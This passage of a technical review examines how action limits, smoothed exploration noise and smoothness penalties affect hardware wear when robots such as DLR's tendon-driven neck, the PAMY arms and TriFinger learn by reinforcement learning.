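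Raffin and colleagues don't specify whether the software adds each change to the measured force or to the previous target. If it uses the previous target, six increases of 5 N bring the target from 10 N to 40 N even when the real tension lags behind. If it uses the measured force, the lag makes the target rise more slowly. A tendon whose tension rises by only 4 N for each requested 5 N would need eight steps to cover the range, and errors in the force sensor would affect every new target.

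The difference affects how fast the tension can rise, but not the highest target tension, because the software clips the total in both versions so that the target cannot exceed 40 N. The difference doesn't affect reversals either, since both versions allow them at every step.

### Why the researchers stopped the first run

Raffin and colleagues first trained the neck with unstructured noise. They had to stop early because the rapidly changing commands were damaging the tendons, and they judged that friction on the bearings would have broken them. They list the force limits as part of the common set-up and mention no exception for this run, so the tendons were wearing out under commands that the action space allowed.

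The researchers don't report how long the run lasted, how many tendons were affected or what the damage looked like. They also give no record of the tension, so readers can't check whether it stayed below 40 N throughout. A controller can overshoot its target when the target keeps moving, but with steps of at most 5 N, an overshoot of half a step would add only 2.5 N. Larger peaks would need another cause, such as a vibration that builds up over several steps. The researchers' explanation, friction, is more plausible than overload, although they present it as an observation and didn't test it separately.

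Friction can do this without high tension. Because the tendons don't touch the column, the bearings are presumably the ones that guide them near the motors. Each change of tension bends the column a little and pulls a short length of tendon over its bearing. If, for illustration, a 5 N change moved the tendon by 0.5 mm and the command reversed at every step, the same half-millimetre of tendon would rub over the bearing 30 times a second. The sliding would add up to 108 metres in two hours. A slow movement of the head spreads the rubbing over a longer stretch of tendon.

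A lower maximum force would have slowed the wear by reducing the pressure on the bearing, but it would also have restricted the poses the neck could reach, since bending the elastic column takes a certain pull. Raffin and colleagues kept the force limits and changed how the commands varied over time.

The stopped run doesn't contradict the narrow claim that force limits keep a motor from pulling hard enough to snap a tendon. The researchers report no tendon snapping this way, but this is weak support for the claim, because they describe no event that would have tested the limit, such as a person holding the head still while the policy tried to move it.

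### The two runs that finished

Raffin and colleagues next trained two policies for two hours each, smoothing the commands differently in each run. In one run, they passed the commands through a low-pass filter, which lets slow variations through and weakens fast ones. Its cutoff was 2 Hz, so it reduces a variation that repeats twice a second to about 71% of its size, and faster variations by more. Commands that reverse at every step repeat 15 times a second, so the filter removes most of that variation. In the other run, they used gSDE's smoother noise and no filter.

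They then compared both policies with an existing model-based controller, which uses equations for the neck's mechanics. It is passivity-based, meaning that engineers designed it around the robot's energy to keep its movements stable. All three followed the same predefined head movement, which lasted about 16 seconds. The table gives the mean results from Raffin, each followed by its published spread.

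| Measure | gSDE | Low-pass filter | Model-based controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error (mm) | 2.65 ± 1.6 | 1.98 ± 1.7 | 1.32 ± 1.2 |
| Orientation error (degrees) | 2.85 ± 2.9 | 3.53 ± 4.0 | 2.90 ± 2.8 |
| Jitter (degrees) | 0.20 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.07 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

Raffin considers the three controllers similarly accurate. This is reasonable for orientation, but the gSDE policy's mean position error was twice that of the model-based controller. The accompanying text puts all the mean orientation errors below 3°, although the filtered policy's was 3.53°. All these errors are within the 10 mm and 5° that counted as success in training, but most exceed the 2 mm and 1° used in the earlier draft. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the draft's 98% success rate, because following a moving target is harder than settling at a fixed one.

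The controllers differed more in jitter. The policy trained with the filter had almost twice as much jitter as the gSDE policy and more than twice as much as the model-based controller. One possible explanation is that the filter smoothed commands before they reached the robot, so training did less to teach the policy to send smooth commands itself. Raffin and colleagues don't examine this explanation or specify whether the filter was still active during the comparison.

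It's also unclear what the jitter figure measures. Raffin defines it as the average absolute change in the action from one time step to the next, but the actions were forces and the figures in the table are in degrees. The figure may instead describe how far the head turned between steps. In that case, it includes movement that the task required, which was roughly the 0.16° measured for the model-based controller. The gSDE policy would have added about 0.04° of unnecessary movement per step and the filtered policy about 0.22°. The filtered policy was the roughest under either interpretation, but only a figure for the commands would relate directly to the damage in the first run.

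The figures come from the finished policies, but the wear that worried the researchers occurred during training, when the commands also contained noise. The main training result is that both two-hour runs finished. Two hours is enough time for about 1,440 full-length trials, each lasting five seconds at 30 commands a second. The tendons survived, but Raffin and colleagues report no inspection afterwards, so it is unclear from the published results how much longer the tendons would have lasted. They also don't say whether they replaced the damaged tendons before the later runs.

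The runs can still be usefully compared because, as far as the published description goes, they used the same robot, task and force limits and differed mainly in how abruptly the commands varied. Unstructured noise soon put the tendons in danger, whereas with either kind of smoothing they lasted two hours. On this neck, the force limits alone were not enough for training to go ahead, but adding smoothing made it possible. The researchers never removed the force limits, so it is unknown whether smoothing alone would have been enough.

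The paper reports one run for each condition on the robot, and a single run can turn out well or badly by chance. Chance is less likely to explain the damage than the accuracy figures, because the mechanism is physically plausible and Raffin and colleagues saw similar problems with unstructured noise on their other two robots. A difference of 0.67 mm between two policies, each trained once, could easily disappear in a second attempt. Raffin and colleagues claim in the abstract of the peer-reviewed version that gSDE allows training on real robots "without loss of performance". The neck experiment cannot confirm this relative to unstructured noise, because the run with unstructured noise produced no policy to compare.

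### The missing comparison with position commands

Because the policy commanded forces in all of these runs, the case for force over motor position still rests on mechanics alone.

A direct test would need the same neck, the same noise and two action spaces that let the head reach the same poses. The noise would have to be smooth in both, because otherwise friction might end the test before any other effect appeared. The experimenter would also have to create the situations where the two kinds of command differ most, for instance by holding the head or giving the opposing motors inconsistent targets, and record the peak tension in each tendon. If the head moved freely throughout, the two action spaces might perform much the same.

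Controlling position instead of force would probably not have saved the tendon in the first run. A position command that jumps back and forth winds the tendon in and out directly, which also rubs it over its bearing. How much it rubs depends on the size of the jumps and how much the tendon stretches. Smoother noise, in turn, does not limit the tension when something blocks the head. Position control and smoother noise therefore address different kinds of tendon damage, and both kinds can occur in the same session when a robot learns by trial and error.

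### The later neck controller commands tendon lengths

Raffin later tried to shorten the training on the same neck. Two hours of trial and error was still long for a robot that wears out, and the training had used no prior knowledge of how the neck moves.

His first change was to let the policy learn from failed trials through hindsight experience replay. When the head missed its target, this method stored an extra copy of the trial with the target replaced by a pose the head had reached. The copy counted as a success, so the policy learned how to reach that pose. This cut the training time to about half the original.

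The second change brought in knowledge that Raffin already had. His pose estimator converts lengths into a pose, and its simplest version is linear:

q = Θᵀl

where l lists the measured lengths, q is the estimated pose and Θ is a table of fitted constants. Running the calculation backwards gives the tendon lengths that should produce a desired pose. A controller that sends these lengths without checking the result is called a feedforward controller. It could already reach some poses with no further training. Raffin then trained a policy to add a correction to its output, and the combination succeeded in more than 90% of training trials after only 15 minutes, which he describes as eight times faster than the original experiment.

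This controller commands tendon lengths, so it is closer to position control than to the force control in Raffin's own safety example. In describing it, Raffin gives no limit on the policy's correction and doesn't mention whether the software still restricted the tendon forces to between 10 N and 40 N. He reports no damage in these runs, but he also gives no measurements of tension or wear. The runs show that a policy can learn quickly on this neck with length commands, but not how well the tendons were protected.

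The feedforward part may make length commands less risky than they would be for a policy that starts from scratch. Its four tendon lengths come from poses that the real neck has held, so they should fit together reasonably well. Four random lengths could easily set opposing tendons against each other. If the designer limited the correction to about a millimetre, the lengths would stay close to a workable combination. The tension would then stay moderate while the head moved freely, though an obstacle could still increase it.

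Shorter training also means less wear. If the later controller also ran at 30 commands a second, 15 minutes of training took 27,000 commands, compared with 216,000 for two hours. Only the correction contains exploration noise, because the feedforward part of each command depends only on the target pose. In the conclusion to the thesis, Raffin gives this as a reason why the feedforward controller reduces wear, and he also credits gSDE's smoother commands. He doesn't measure the two effects separately on the neck.

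The slides for Raffin's thesis defence in October 2025 have the same emphasis. The measures Raffin lists against wear from exploration are smooth exploration, the feedforward controller and, for the walking robot, rhythmic movements that an engineer specifies in advance. Bounded tendon forces are not on the list, which is consistent with the neck experiment, where the forces were bounded from the start and wear still stopped the run.

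Raffin writes in his thesis that a learning robot could still get into dangerous situations despite smoother exploration and expert knowledge, and that a person had to step in during some of his experiments. For future work, he suggests hard constraints that keep a robot out of dangerous states.

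## Experiments on rapid commands and wear

A policy can still swing the tension rapidly back and forth within a tension limit, and Raffin and colleagues had to stop their first run on David's neck because of such swings. Researchers have tried to reduce the swings by smoothing the exploration noise, restricting how fast commands can change, and training policies to prefer steady commands. Almost all of these researchers measured the commands rather than the wear, so evidence linking the swings to tendon life has to come from engineers' tests of ropes.

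### How gSDE smooths exploration noise

Generalized state-dependent exploration (gSDE) calculates the noise from the robot's current situation instead of drawing it afresh at every step. A policy network processes the sensor readings in layers, and its last layer before the output produces a list of numbers, the features z(s). The policy's preferred command μ(s) is a weighted sum of these features. gSDE adds a second weighted sum with random weights θ:

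a = μ(s) + θ z(s)

The program draws the random weights θ from a bell curve, keeps them for n steps and then draws new ones. For example, if two features are 0.50 and −0.20 and their weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the noise is 0.130. One step later, the robot has moved slightly and the features are 0.52 and −0.18, so the noise is 0.138. If the program had drawn new weights for that step, such as −0.2 and 0.4, the noise would have jumped to −0.176.

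With n = 1, the weights change at every step and the noise is unstructured. With n equal to the length of an episode, gSDE works like the original state-dependent exploration from 2008, in which the robot tries only one pattern of noise per episode and so explores too little if episodes are long. At 30 commands a second, n = 8 gives a new pattern about four times a second.

The older method also calculated the noise from the raw state. The spread of the noise for one command was then

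√(Σ (σᵢsᵢ)²)

where sᵢ is one sensor reading and σᵢ the spread of its random weight. Other things being equal, a robot with 36 readings would get twice as much noise as a robot with nine, so an engineer had to retune the method for each machine. With features, the spread depends on the network's design instead. Because the formula gives the exact spread of the noise in each state, the learning algorithm can adjust σ during training.

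gSDE doesn't rule out any sequence of commands. The noise can still jump whenever the program redraws the weights, and between redraws it is only as smooth as the features. If the neck vibrates or a sensor gives noisy readings, the features change quickly and so does the noise. gSDE therefore makes rapid reversals less common, but it does not make a robot safe by construction against wear.

### The continuity cost and what it leaves out

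To compare kinds of noise in simulation, Raffin and colleagues defined a continuity cost:

C = 100 × average of ((aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) / Δ)²

where aₜ is the command at step t and Δ is the width of its permitted range. A constant command scores 0, and a command that jumps from one limit to the other at every step scores 100. Commands drawn uniformly at random score about 17. Raffin and colleagues treat the cost during training as a proxy for wear.

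Because the formula squares each change, it gives extra weight to large ones. Over 100 steps, a single jump across the whole range adds as much to the cost as changing the command by 10% of the range at every step, although the small changes add up to ten times as much movement. The cost is therefore a better guide to fatigue than to rubbing. It is also the same for a steady ramp and a zigzag with equally large steps.

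A low continuity cost does not rule out wear, as the neck shows. If the software adds each change to the previous target, the target force can move by at most 5 N per step within a 30 N range. The continuity cost of the target forces then cannot exceed 2.8, and random changes would give about 0.9. Both values are below the 3.6 to 5.1 that unstructured noise scored in the simulations described below, yet the neck's tendons were wearing out. The cost is useful for comparing two kinds of noise on the same robot with the same action space, but there is no particular value at which wear becomes acceptable.

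The neck study also calls the jitter of its finished controllers "continuity cost", but those figures are in degrees and can't be compared with the simulation scores.

### The simulation study

Raffin and colleagues tested each kind of noise on four tasks in PyBullet, a free physics simulator. In each task, a simulated body with one or more legs learns to move forward. They trained every policy with SAC and updated the networks only after each episode, as on the real robot. For each combination of task and noise, they did ten runs of 1 million steps. Every 10,000 steps, they tested the policy without noise for 20 episodes.

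Two of the alternatives to gSDE are correlated noise, in which each random value stays close to the previous one, and parameter noise, which randomly alters the weights of the policy network instead of the commands. The table gives the average return (total reward) in the tests, followed by the continuity cost during training.

| Noise during training | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
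| None | 2,562 / 2.6 | 2,600 / 2.0 | 1,661 / 1.8 | 2,216 / 1.8 |
| Unstructured | 2,994 / 4.8 | 3,394 / 5.1 | 2,434 / 3.6 | 2,225 / 3.6 |
| Correlated | 2,692 / 2.9 | 2,849 / 2.3 | 2,200 / 2.1 | 2,089 / 2.0 |
| Parameter | 2,834 / 2.9 | 3,294 / 2.1 | 1,685 / 2.2 | 2,294 / 1.8 |
| gSDE, n = 8 | 2,850 / 4.1 | 3,459 / 3.9 | 2,646 / 2.4 | 2,341 / 2.5 |
| gSDE, n = 64 | 2,970 / 3.5 | 3,160 / 3.5 | 2,476 / 2.0 | 2,324 / 2.3 |

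On Hopper, gSDE with n = 8 lowered the continuity cost from 3.6 to 2.4 compared with unstructured noise, while the return rose from 2,434 to 2,646. The cost fell by 15% to 33% on all four tasks, much more than the uncertainty in the averages. The effect on return is less certain. The gain on Hopper is about the size of its standard error, and the return on HalfCheetah fell by 144. The gain reached twice its standard error only on Walker2D. In the abstract of his thesis, Raffin describes smoothness and performance as a trade-off, which fits these figures better than a claim that gSDE improves both.

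gSDE wasn't the smoothest option either. Parameter noise had a lower cost than gSDE with n = 8 on every task. On Ant it roughly halved the cost for a return only 5% lower, which might be a good exchange on a fragile robot. Its weakness was Hopper, where the policy did hardly better than with no noise at all.

The runs without noise still had costs between 1.8 and 2.6, about half those with unstructured noise. Better noise can't remove this remaining cost, some of which is unavoidable because a moving body needs changing commands, and some of which may be jitter from the policy itself.

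The best value of n depends on the learning algorithm. SAC worked well with a wide range of values, but proximal policy optimization (PPO) was sensitive to n on Walker2D. All of these results are about commands, and no tendon or gear wore down in any of the runs.

### Restricting how fast commands can change

A rate limit prevents large jumps between commands but still allows small reversals, as in the neck experiment. It also makes the available commands depend on the previous one, so the policy's inputs must include that command or a measurement that reflects it.

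A low-pass filter lets the policy output any command, then blends each command with earlier ones. The simplest version moves its output a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest command. For a cutoff of 2 Hz and 30 commands a second, the fraction is about a third. If a policy alternates between 10 N and 40 N at every step, the filtered command swings by only about 6 N. However, the filter delays the robot's response by roughly 80 milliseconds. Its output also depends on earlier commands, so the same command can have different effects. Raffin and colleagues make a similar objection to correlated noise, which depends on past values that are not part of the state.

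Some filters can also push a command past the limit. A second-order Butterworth filter, a common design, overshoots a sudden step by about 4%, so a jump from 10 N to 40 N would briefly produce a command of 41.3 N. To guarantee a maximum of 40 N, a designer has to apply the limit after the filter.

Another remedy, also used on the neck, is to have the policy command changes instead of absolute values. How well this works depends on how the low-level controller carries out those changes. Azimi and colleagues compared commanding position changes with commanding velocities, for both the joints and the hand, on a commercial seven-joint Franka arm. They trained the policies in simulation and ran them on the real arm. Joint velocity commands gave the smoothest movement and the best results in picking up and pushing a block.

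Changes of joint position and velocity commands both avoid large jumps in the target, so the difference in smoothness probably comes from the controller and its settings. In the position controller's formula, the spring-like pull weakens as the joint approaches its target. The pull returns when the next command arrives 40 milliseconds later, which could make the arm speed up and slow down 25 times a second. A constant velocity command keeps the joint moving at a steady speed.

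### Training the policy to be smooth

Smoothness terms leave the action space unchanged and add a penalty to the training loss, so that the policy learns to give steadier commands. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced CAPS, a well-known method of this kind. CAPS penalizes the policy for giving different commands in two consecutive states, and for giving different commands in a real state and a slightly altered copy of it. The second penalty makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise.

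The same paper introduced a smoothness score that later studies have adopted. The calculation splits the sequence of commands into sine waves and combines their amplitudes Mᵢ and frequencies fᵢ:

Sm = (2 / (n f)) × Σ Mᵢfᵢ

where n is the number of waves and f is the number of commands per second. A higher score means rougher commands. A rapid zigzag scores higher than a slow ramp made of equally large steps, which makes the score better than the continuity cost at detecting reversals. *DAMPER* (2026), for example, uses this kind of score to compare its own method with five others on six simulated tasks.

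A later variant, Grad-CAPS, penalizes changes of direction more than steady changes. Its penalty grows with the size of aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁, which is zero for a steady rise through 10, 15 and 20 N, but −10 N for a rise and fall through 10, 15 and 10 N. The penalty therefore targets the back-and-forth movement that rubs a tendon over its bearing. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, combine it with a term that keeps each command close to what the network predicted one step earlier, and test the combination in simulation.

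*Athena-WBC* (2026) compares the two penalties in controllers for a humanoid robot. Without any smoothness term, the commands contained more rapid variation than those of a baseline controller on 4,309 of 4,319 motion clips. Grad-CAPS reduced this variation below the baseline level on most clips, but CAPS did so on only 584. A stronger CAPS penalty might have narrowed the gap. The result without a smoothness term suggests that a policy trained only to follow a movement accurately can learn to issue rapidly changing commands, in which case better exploration noise would not be enough to prevent them.

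*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent test on hardware. Its method, CATS, keeps only the penalty on consecutive states and raises its strength steadily from zero during training. Across five simulated tasks and two learning algorithms, CATS lowered the smoothness score by 63% on average without reducing the return.

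Ahn and colleagues also prove that the penalty limits how much commands differ between states that can lead to the same next state, because it pulls both commands towards the command in that next state. On average, the squared difference between the two commands is at most twice the penalty. When nearby states often lead to the same next state, the policy also becomes less sensitive to small sensor errors. These errors still bring back much of the roughness. On Hopper with SAC, the roughness score for CATS rose from 0.26 with clean readings to 1.43 with the noisiest ones, compared with 2.50 for the policy without a penalty.

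When a real Franka arm placed a cube, the score was 0.98 for PPO alone and 0.09 for both CAPS and CATS. In a task that required the arm to hold its hand within 10 cm of a target for one second, CATS succeeded on 72% of 36 targets and PPO alone on 8%. Smoother commands evidently improved the arm's performance as well as reducing the strain on it. However, Ahn and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method on each task, and they did not measure wear or motor load.

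These policies were all trained in simulation, where rough commands do no harm. CATS increases the penalty gradually, which is the wrong timing for learning on hardware because the penalty is weakest at the start, when the policy is least reliable. When the penalty was applied at full strength from the beginning, the average return matched or exceeded that of training without a penalty in four of six combinations of task and algorithm, but on Ant with SAC it fell from 3,656 to 2,572.

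The penalty also smooths only the policy's preferred command, not the exploration noise. Raffin and colleagues criticize CAPS for this and conclude that CAPS restricts training to simulation. A robot learning on its own hardware would need smoother noise as well. Penalizing command changes through the reward, as on the neck, doesn't always help either. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work in which such penalties made commands rougher when the task rarely gave rewards.

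### Fatigue tests on ropes used as tendons

How much a tendon benefits from fewer reversals depends on its material, the load and the pulley it bends around. In *Strength of Synthetic Fiber Ropes Degraded by Repetitive Bending*, Horigome, Endo and Suzumori (2015) pulled 2 mm thick ropes back and forth over 24 mm pulleys 70,000 times at a tension of 31.3 N, which is within the range allowed on David's neck. Steel rope and rope made of Dyneema, a polyethylene fibre that resists rubbing, kept over 95% of their strength. A Zylon rope covered with Dyneema kept about 30%, which the researchers attribute to the Zylon fibres rubbing against each other.

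The Zylon rope could originally hold 2,990 N. The test loaded it to only about 1% of that, yet the rope lost most of its strength, so a low limit on tension doesn't prevent wear in every rope. But even the worn rope could hold roughly 900 N, so a 40 N pull would not have snapped it.

At 30 commands a second, a policy could reverse a tendon's direction 70,000 times in 39 minutes, whereas the test took nearly ten hours. But the two aren't equivalent, because each stroke in the test moved the rope 343 mm, while one command on the neck moves a tendon only slightly.

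Larger loads shorten a rope's life. *Synthetic Fiber Capstan Drives For Highly Efficient, Torque Controlled, Robotic Applications* (Mazumdar, Spencer and colleagues, 2016) reports tests at Sandia National Laboratories on 3 mm ropes of Vectran, another synthetic fibre, for walking robots. One motor moved the joint through a walking motion while another pulled on the rope with the matching torque. With a peak torque of 125 newton-metres, a rope lasted 32,500 cycles. Reducing the peak by 20% made the rope last nearly three times as long. This is close to the inverse fifth power assumed in the earlier fatigue calculation.

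The fifth-power rule failed at lower loads. In a test at 60 newton-metres, using a motion recorded from a robot's ankle, a rope survived 247,614 cycles. That is about 2.6 times as many as at 100 newton-metres, while the rule predicts about 13 times as many. The ankle motion differed from the earlier one, so load isn't the only possible explanation, but a designer can't safely use tests at high loads to predict how long a tendon will survive small, frequent reversals.

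The Sandia tests also support keeping a minimum tension on the ropes. Mazumdar and colleagues found that slack exposed ropes to sudden shocks, and that tightening them more raised their life from 22,000 to 32,500 cycles. Pulley size mattered even more for steel. A steel cable on pulleys much smaller than its manufacturer recommends failed after 3,381 cycles. *Investigation of Repetitive Bending Durability of Synthetic Fiber Ropes*, which covers ten synthetic and two steel ropes, reports that some synthetic ropes outperform steel on small pulleys or at high tension.

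Permanent stretching makes a tendon's length a less reliable guide to the robot's pose, and a tension limit does help against it. In *Modeling of Synthetic Fiber Ropes and Frequency Response of Long-Distance Cable-Pulley System*, Takata, Endo and colleagues (2018) pulled several ropes to 1,000 N five times. The first pull left the Dyneema rope about 5.5% longer, but the later pulls added only about 0.1%. Apart from slow creep, such a rope gains more permanent stretch only when the tension exceeds its previous maximum. If a technician pulls a new tendon to well above the policy's tension limit before training, the policy's commands should add little permanent stretch.

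None of these rope tests used commands from a learning policy. The Sandia method could test such commands, since it already replays a robot's recorded movements on a test bench. An experimenter could record tendon movements during one session with unstructured noise and another with gSDE, both within the same tension limits, and replay each recording on new ropes until they fail. The comparison would show how much longer a tendon lasts for a given reduction in continuity cost, at least for that rope and pulley.

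## Reports from other robots trained with limited actions

Several research groups have run robots for days or weeks while limiting force, torque or pressure. Their reports isolate the effect of the limits less cleanly than a rope test isolates the effect of load. But they describe complete robots, and some cover far more running time than the two-hour sessions on David's neck.

### A tendon-driven arm with pneumatic muscles

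*Safe & Accurate at Speed with Tendons* (Guist, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) describes PAMY2, a robot arm with four joints that is about the size of a human arm. Pneumatic muscles in its base pull on the joints through tendons. Each muscle is a flexible tube that shortens as it fills with compressed air. The muscles can only pull, so they work in opposing pairs.

During RL, the policy commands a change in the target pressure of each muscle. At a given length, a muscle pulls roughly in proportion to its pressure, and it pulls less as it shortens. A maximum pressure therefore limits the force that the muscle can produce by itself, but a swinging arm can still stretch the muscle and load the tendon beyond that limit.

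Guist and colleagues ran the arm continuously for about 25 days and found no significant wear or damage. The commands came from a fixed program, not a learning policy, and mixed random combinations of sine waves of up to 10 Hz with slow and fast jumps between set pressures. Each round included a reset, in which the program sent a standard series of pressures without correcting for the arm's measured position. A stretched tendon or stiffer joint would therefore have changed where the arm came to rest, but its resting position hardly changed over the 25 days.

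The run is good evidence that the arm can survive vigorous movement, but the researchers had also redesigned the arm to reduce friction. Its tendons are Dyneema strings 1.8 mm thick that can carry about 5,000 N. They run through oiled tubes of low-friction plastic, and ball bearings replaced the sliding bearings of an earlier arm. In a separate test, two muscles pulled a tendon back and forth through a tube about 6,000 times in half an hour, and a thermal camera showed that the new type of tube stayed much cooler than the old one. Rubbing threatened the tendons on David's neck, so the tubes and bearings may explain PAMY2's durability at least as well as its pressure limits do.

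Guist and colleagues also measured how hard the arm hits an obstacle by driving it into a force sensor behind a spring and a rubber cover. They compared the peak forces with published figures for two motor-driven arms, the Franka Panda and the UR5e. PAMY2 produced similar forces at almost four times the speed. They attribute this mainly to the arm's low inertia, since its moving parts weigh only about 1.3 kg. The formula used earlier for a slack cable, peak force = v√(km), supports this explanation, because an arm moving four times as fast hits the same spring with the same force only if its effective mass is a sixteenth as large.

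The low impact force therefore comes from the hardware, and it doesn't make the arm harmless. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, models the hand and face as springs with a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a pain threshold of 65 N. If all 1.3 kg moved with the point of contact, the force would be 312 N at 1 m/s, and the arm would reach the threshold at only 0.2 m/s. The effective mass is smaller in practice, so the threshold speed is somewhat higher, but the racket moved at up to 12 m/s in the table-tennis experiment. Guist and colleagues warn that the arm could seriously injure a person at full speed.

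In that experiment, PAMY2 learned to smash table-tennis balls. The reward rose with the speed and accuracy of the returned ball, which encouraged violent movement. With real balls, the finished policy reached ball speeds of about 20 m/s. During training, however, the policy learned to gain speed by moving along the end of the second joint's range before striking. This repeatedly drove the arm towards its joint limits, which wears the robot, so the researchers added a small penalty to the reward. They report that the arm needed no other safety measure, but the pressure limits had evidently not kept the joints away from their stops.

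### The earlier arm and how its pressure limits worked

The same penalty was not necessary on the predecessor, PAMY1. In *Learning to Play Table Tennis From Scratch using Muscular Robots*, Büchler, Guist and colleagues (2020) trained that arm once to return balls and once to smash them. The policy changed the target pressures of eight muscles 100 times a second, within a range of 0 to 3 bar. Each task took 1.5 million steps, or a little over four hours of play. Including pauses to reset the arm, the robot was in use for just over 14 hours per task and made about 15,000 strokes. Büchler and colleagues stopped training because learning had levelled off, not because of a hardware problem.

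They had chosen the pressure ranges to protect the joints. When a joint swings towards one end of its travel, the muscle on the other side stretches. With the right pressure ranges, this muscle is almost fully stretched just before the joint reaches its limit, so it brakes the movement. Limiting the pressure therefore keeps the joint from travelling too far. No joint exceeded its limits during training, even though the policy started with random weights and learned to switch muscles from minimum to maximum pressure in the middle of a stroke.

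PAMY2 responds faster to changes in pressure, and Guist and colleagues give this as one reason it hit its joint limits so often. A pressure range that suits one arm may therefore be too wide for a faster version of the same design. The designer would have to work out the range again after changing the valves, the air tubes or the mass of the arm. A range narrow enough to keep the faster arm from hitting its joint limits would presumably also have slowed its smashes.

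Both arms used unstructured noise, the kind that nearly ruined the tendons on David's neck. On PAMY1, it caused no reported damage in 28 hours. One likely reason is that air takes time to flow in and out of a muscle, so the muscle acts as a low-pass filter between the policy and the tendon. If the target pressure reverses 100 times a second, the real pressure barely changes and the tendon hardly moves. The motors on David's neck track their force targets much more quickly, so more of the noise reaches the tendons. Büchler and colleagues attribute the lack of damage to the softness of the muscles in general. They presume that the same commands would damage or badly wear a motor-driven arm of similar size, but they didn't test one.

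Both real arms also avoided collisions during training because they swung at balls that a computer simulated from recorded flight paths. Büchler and colleagues introduced this method mainly to avoid collecting thousands of balls. PAMY1 played with real balls only in the final tests, which consisted of 107 attempts to return a ball and 128 attempts to smash one. These reports therefore provide little evidence about how a pressure limit protects an arm that often hits things.

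### Torque limits on a shared robot

*TriFinger* (Wüthrich, Widmaier and colleagues, 2020) describes a tabletop robot of the same name whose three fingers push and lift small objects. The team designed it to run unpredictable programs without supervision, and collisions are routine. Each finger has three motorized joints. A user's program sends nine torques, one for each joint, up to 1,000 times a second. It can also send target angles, which a position controller converts into torques.

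All commands pass through a program that the user cannot bypass, which clips any torque above a maximum. Wüthrich and colleagues chose this maximum to keep the motors from overheating. A second check adds artificial damping to keep the fingers from moving too fast. A third pushes a joint back if it leaves its permitted range, partly to keep the fingers away from the electronics. The last two checks stop the robot if commands arrive late or the computer crashes. The user's program can read back the torque that the robot applied, so a learning algorithm can tell when the software has changed its command.

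None of these checks prevents the fingers from hitting each other or an object. The designers relied on the hardware to withstand these collisions. The fingertips are soft, and the gearing is low enough that an outside force can turn the motors backwards, so the joint gives way instead of breaking. A torque limit suits such a finger well because the motor's torque translates fairly directly into force at the tip. In a highly geared finger, friction and the motor's inertia would make this relationship less direct.

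Wüthrich and colleagues tested RL on TriFinger for 23 minutes, in 700 attempts of two seconds each. The fingers had to reach random targets. At first they moved jerkily and often collided, but by the end they came within about 2 cm of their targets. The policy commanded joint angles rather than torques, though the torque limit still applied. The test shows that position commands can work for a policy that has just started learning if something else limits the torque, but 23 minutes is too short to reveal much wear.

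In the longer tests, a single finger repeated a fast, programmed motion in free space until a part failed. In one test, the timing belt, which carries the motor's rotation to the joint, broke after 79 days. In another, the printed shell of the middle link broke after 72 days, and the designers have since changed that part. These failures fit the earlier argument about fatigue. Wüthrich and colleagues suspect that the repetitive motion stressed the belt unevenly, so varied movements might have damaged it less.

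Wüthrich and colleagues also ran random motions for a week on two robots of a sturdier version, TriFingerPro. The fingers hit each other and nearby objects throughout, and nothing broke. This resembles the start of RL training more closely than the single-finger tests do, although they say the numbers are too small for statistical conclusions.

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (2023) describes a later competition in which teams remotely used seven TriFingerPro robots. To protect the robots, the organizers relied on sturdy hardware, limits on torque and joint position, and an automatic self-test after every run. The self-test cannot prevent damage, but it can stop the next team's program from running on a damaged finger and worsening the damage. The teams learned from recorded data, so the robots mostly ran policies that had already had some training.

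### Limiting contact force through the position error

TriFinger clips the torque after the position controller has calculated it. A designer can also clip the error that goes into the controller. SERL, an open-source software package for RL on real robot arms, and its successor HIL-SERL limit contact forces in this way. The policy commands a position for the robot's hand, and a compliant controller pulls the hand towards it with the force

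F = K e + D ė

where e is the distance still to go, ė is the rate at which that distance changes, and K and D are the stiffness and damping. If the controller never lets e exceed a maximum Δ in either direction, the force cannot exceed

KΔ + 2DΔf

where f is the number of control steps per second. The second term covers the extreme case in which the error jumps from one limit to the other in a single step.

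Suppose the stiffness K is 2,000 N/m and the position error is clipped to a Δ of 5 mm. A hand pressing steadily on a table then pushes with at most 10 N, even if the policy commands a position 20 cm below the surface. Without clipping, the same command would produce 400 N. Clipping therefore makes a position command behave much like a force command once the hand is in contact, while the policy can still use positions to move through free space.

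The damping term weakens the guarantee because, with D = 40 N·s/m and 1,000 control steps a second, it can add as much as 400 N for one millisecond. A controller that moves its target gradually stays far below this, but a designer who wants a strict limit of 10 N would also have to clip the total force. Like a limit on tendon force, the formula doesn't cover the impact when a moving hand first touches something.

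### A company's claims about humanoid robots

The manufacturer Humanoid reports RL on a larger scale but with less detail. According to its *KinetIQ Ascend*, the company's humanoid robots improved at several industrial tasks through real-world RL. In one task, a robot moved steel bearing rings from a bin to a conveyor, and its output rose by 42%. In another, a robot lifted a container with both arms, and its success rate rose from 78% to 99%. The company says the learning took only a few days.

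The company reported these figures itself, and its summary doesn't mention any limits on the robots' actions, how many hours each robot ran, or any damage. The robots had first learned by imitating people, so they skipped the stage of random commands that worries Raffin most. Their faster movements could still increase wear. In the bearing-ring task, the robot worked at 1.5 times the speed of the human demonstrations. If every movement sped up by that factor, the moving parts would carry 2.25 times as much kinetic energy. Output and success rates don't show whether the gears and joints can withstand these speeds for years.

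### The walking robot and the racing car at DLR

Two other robots in the same laboratory as the neck learned without force commands. One of them, bert, is a four-legged robot that weighs about 3.1 kg and is the size of a cat. Its policy commanded motor positions. Raffin used gSDE for exploration and penalised jerky movement in the reward. The robot began to move forwards after three hours of training, and its walk became steadier after five or six.

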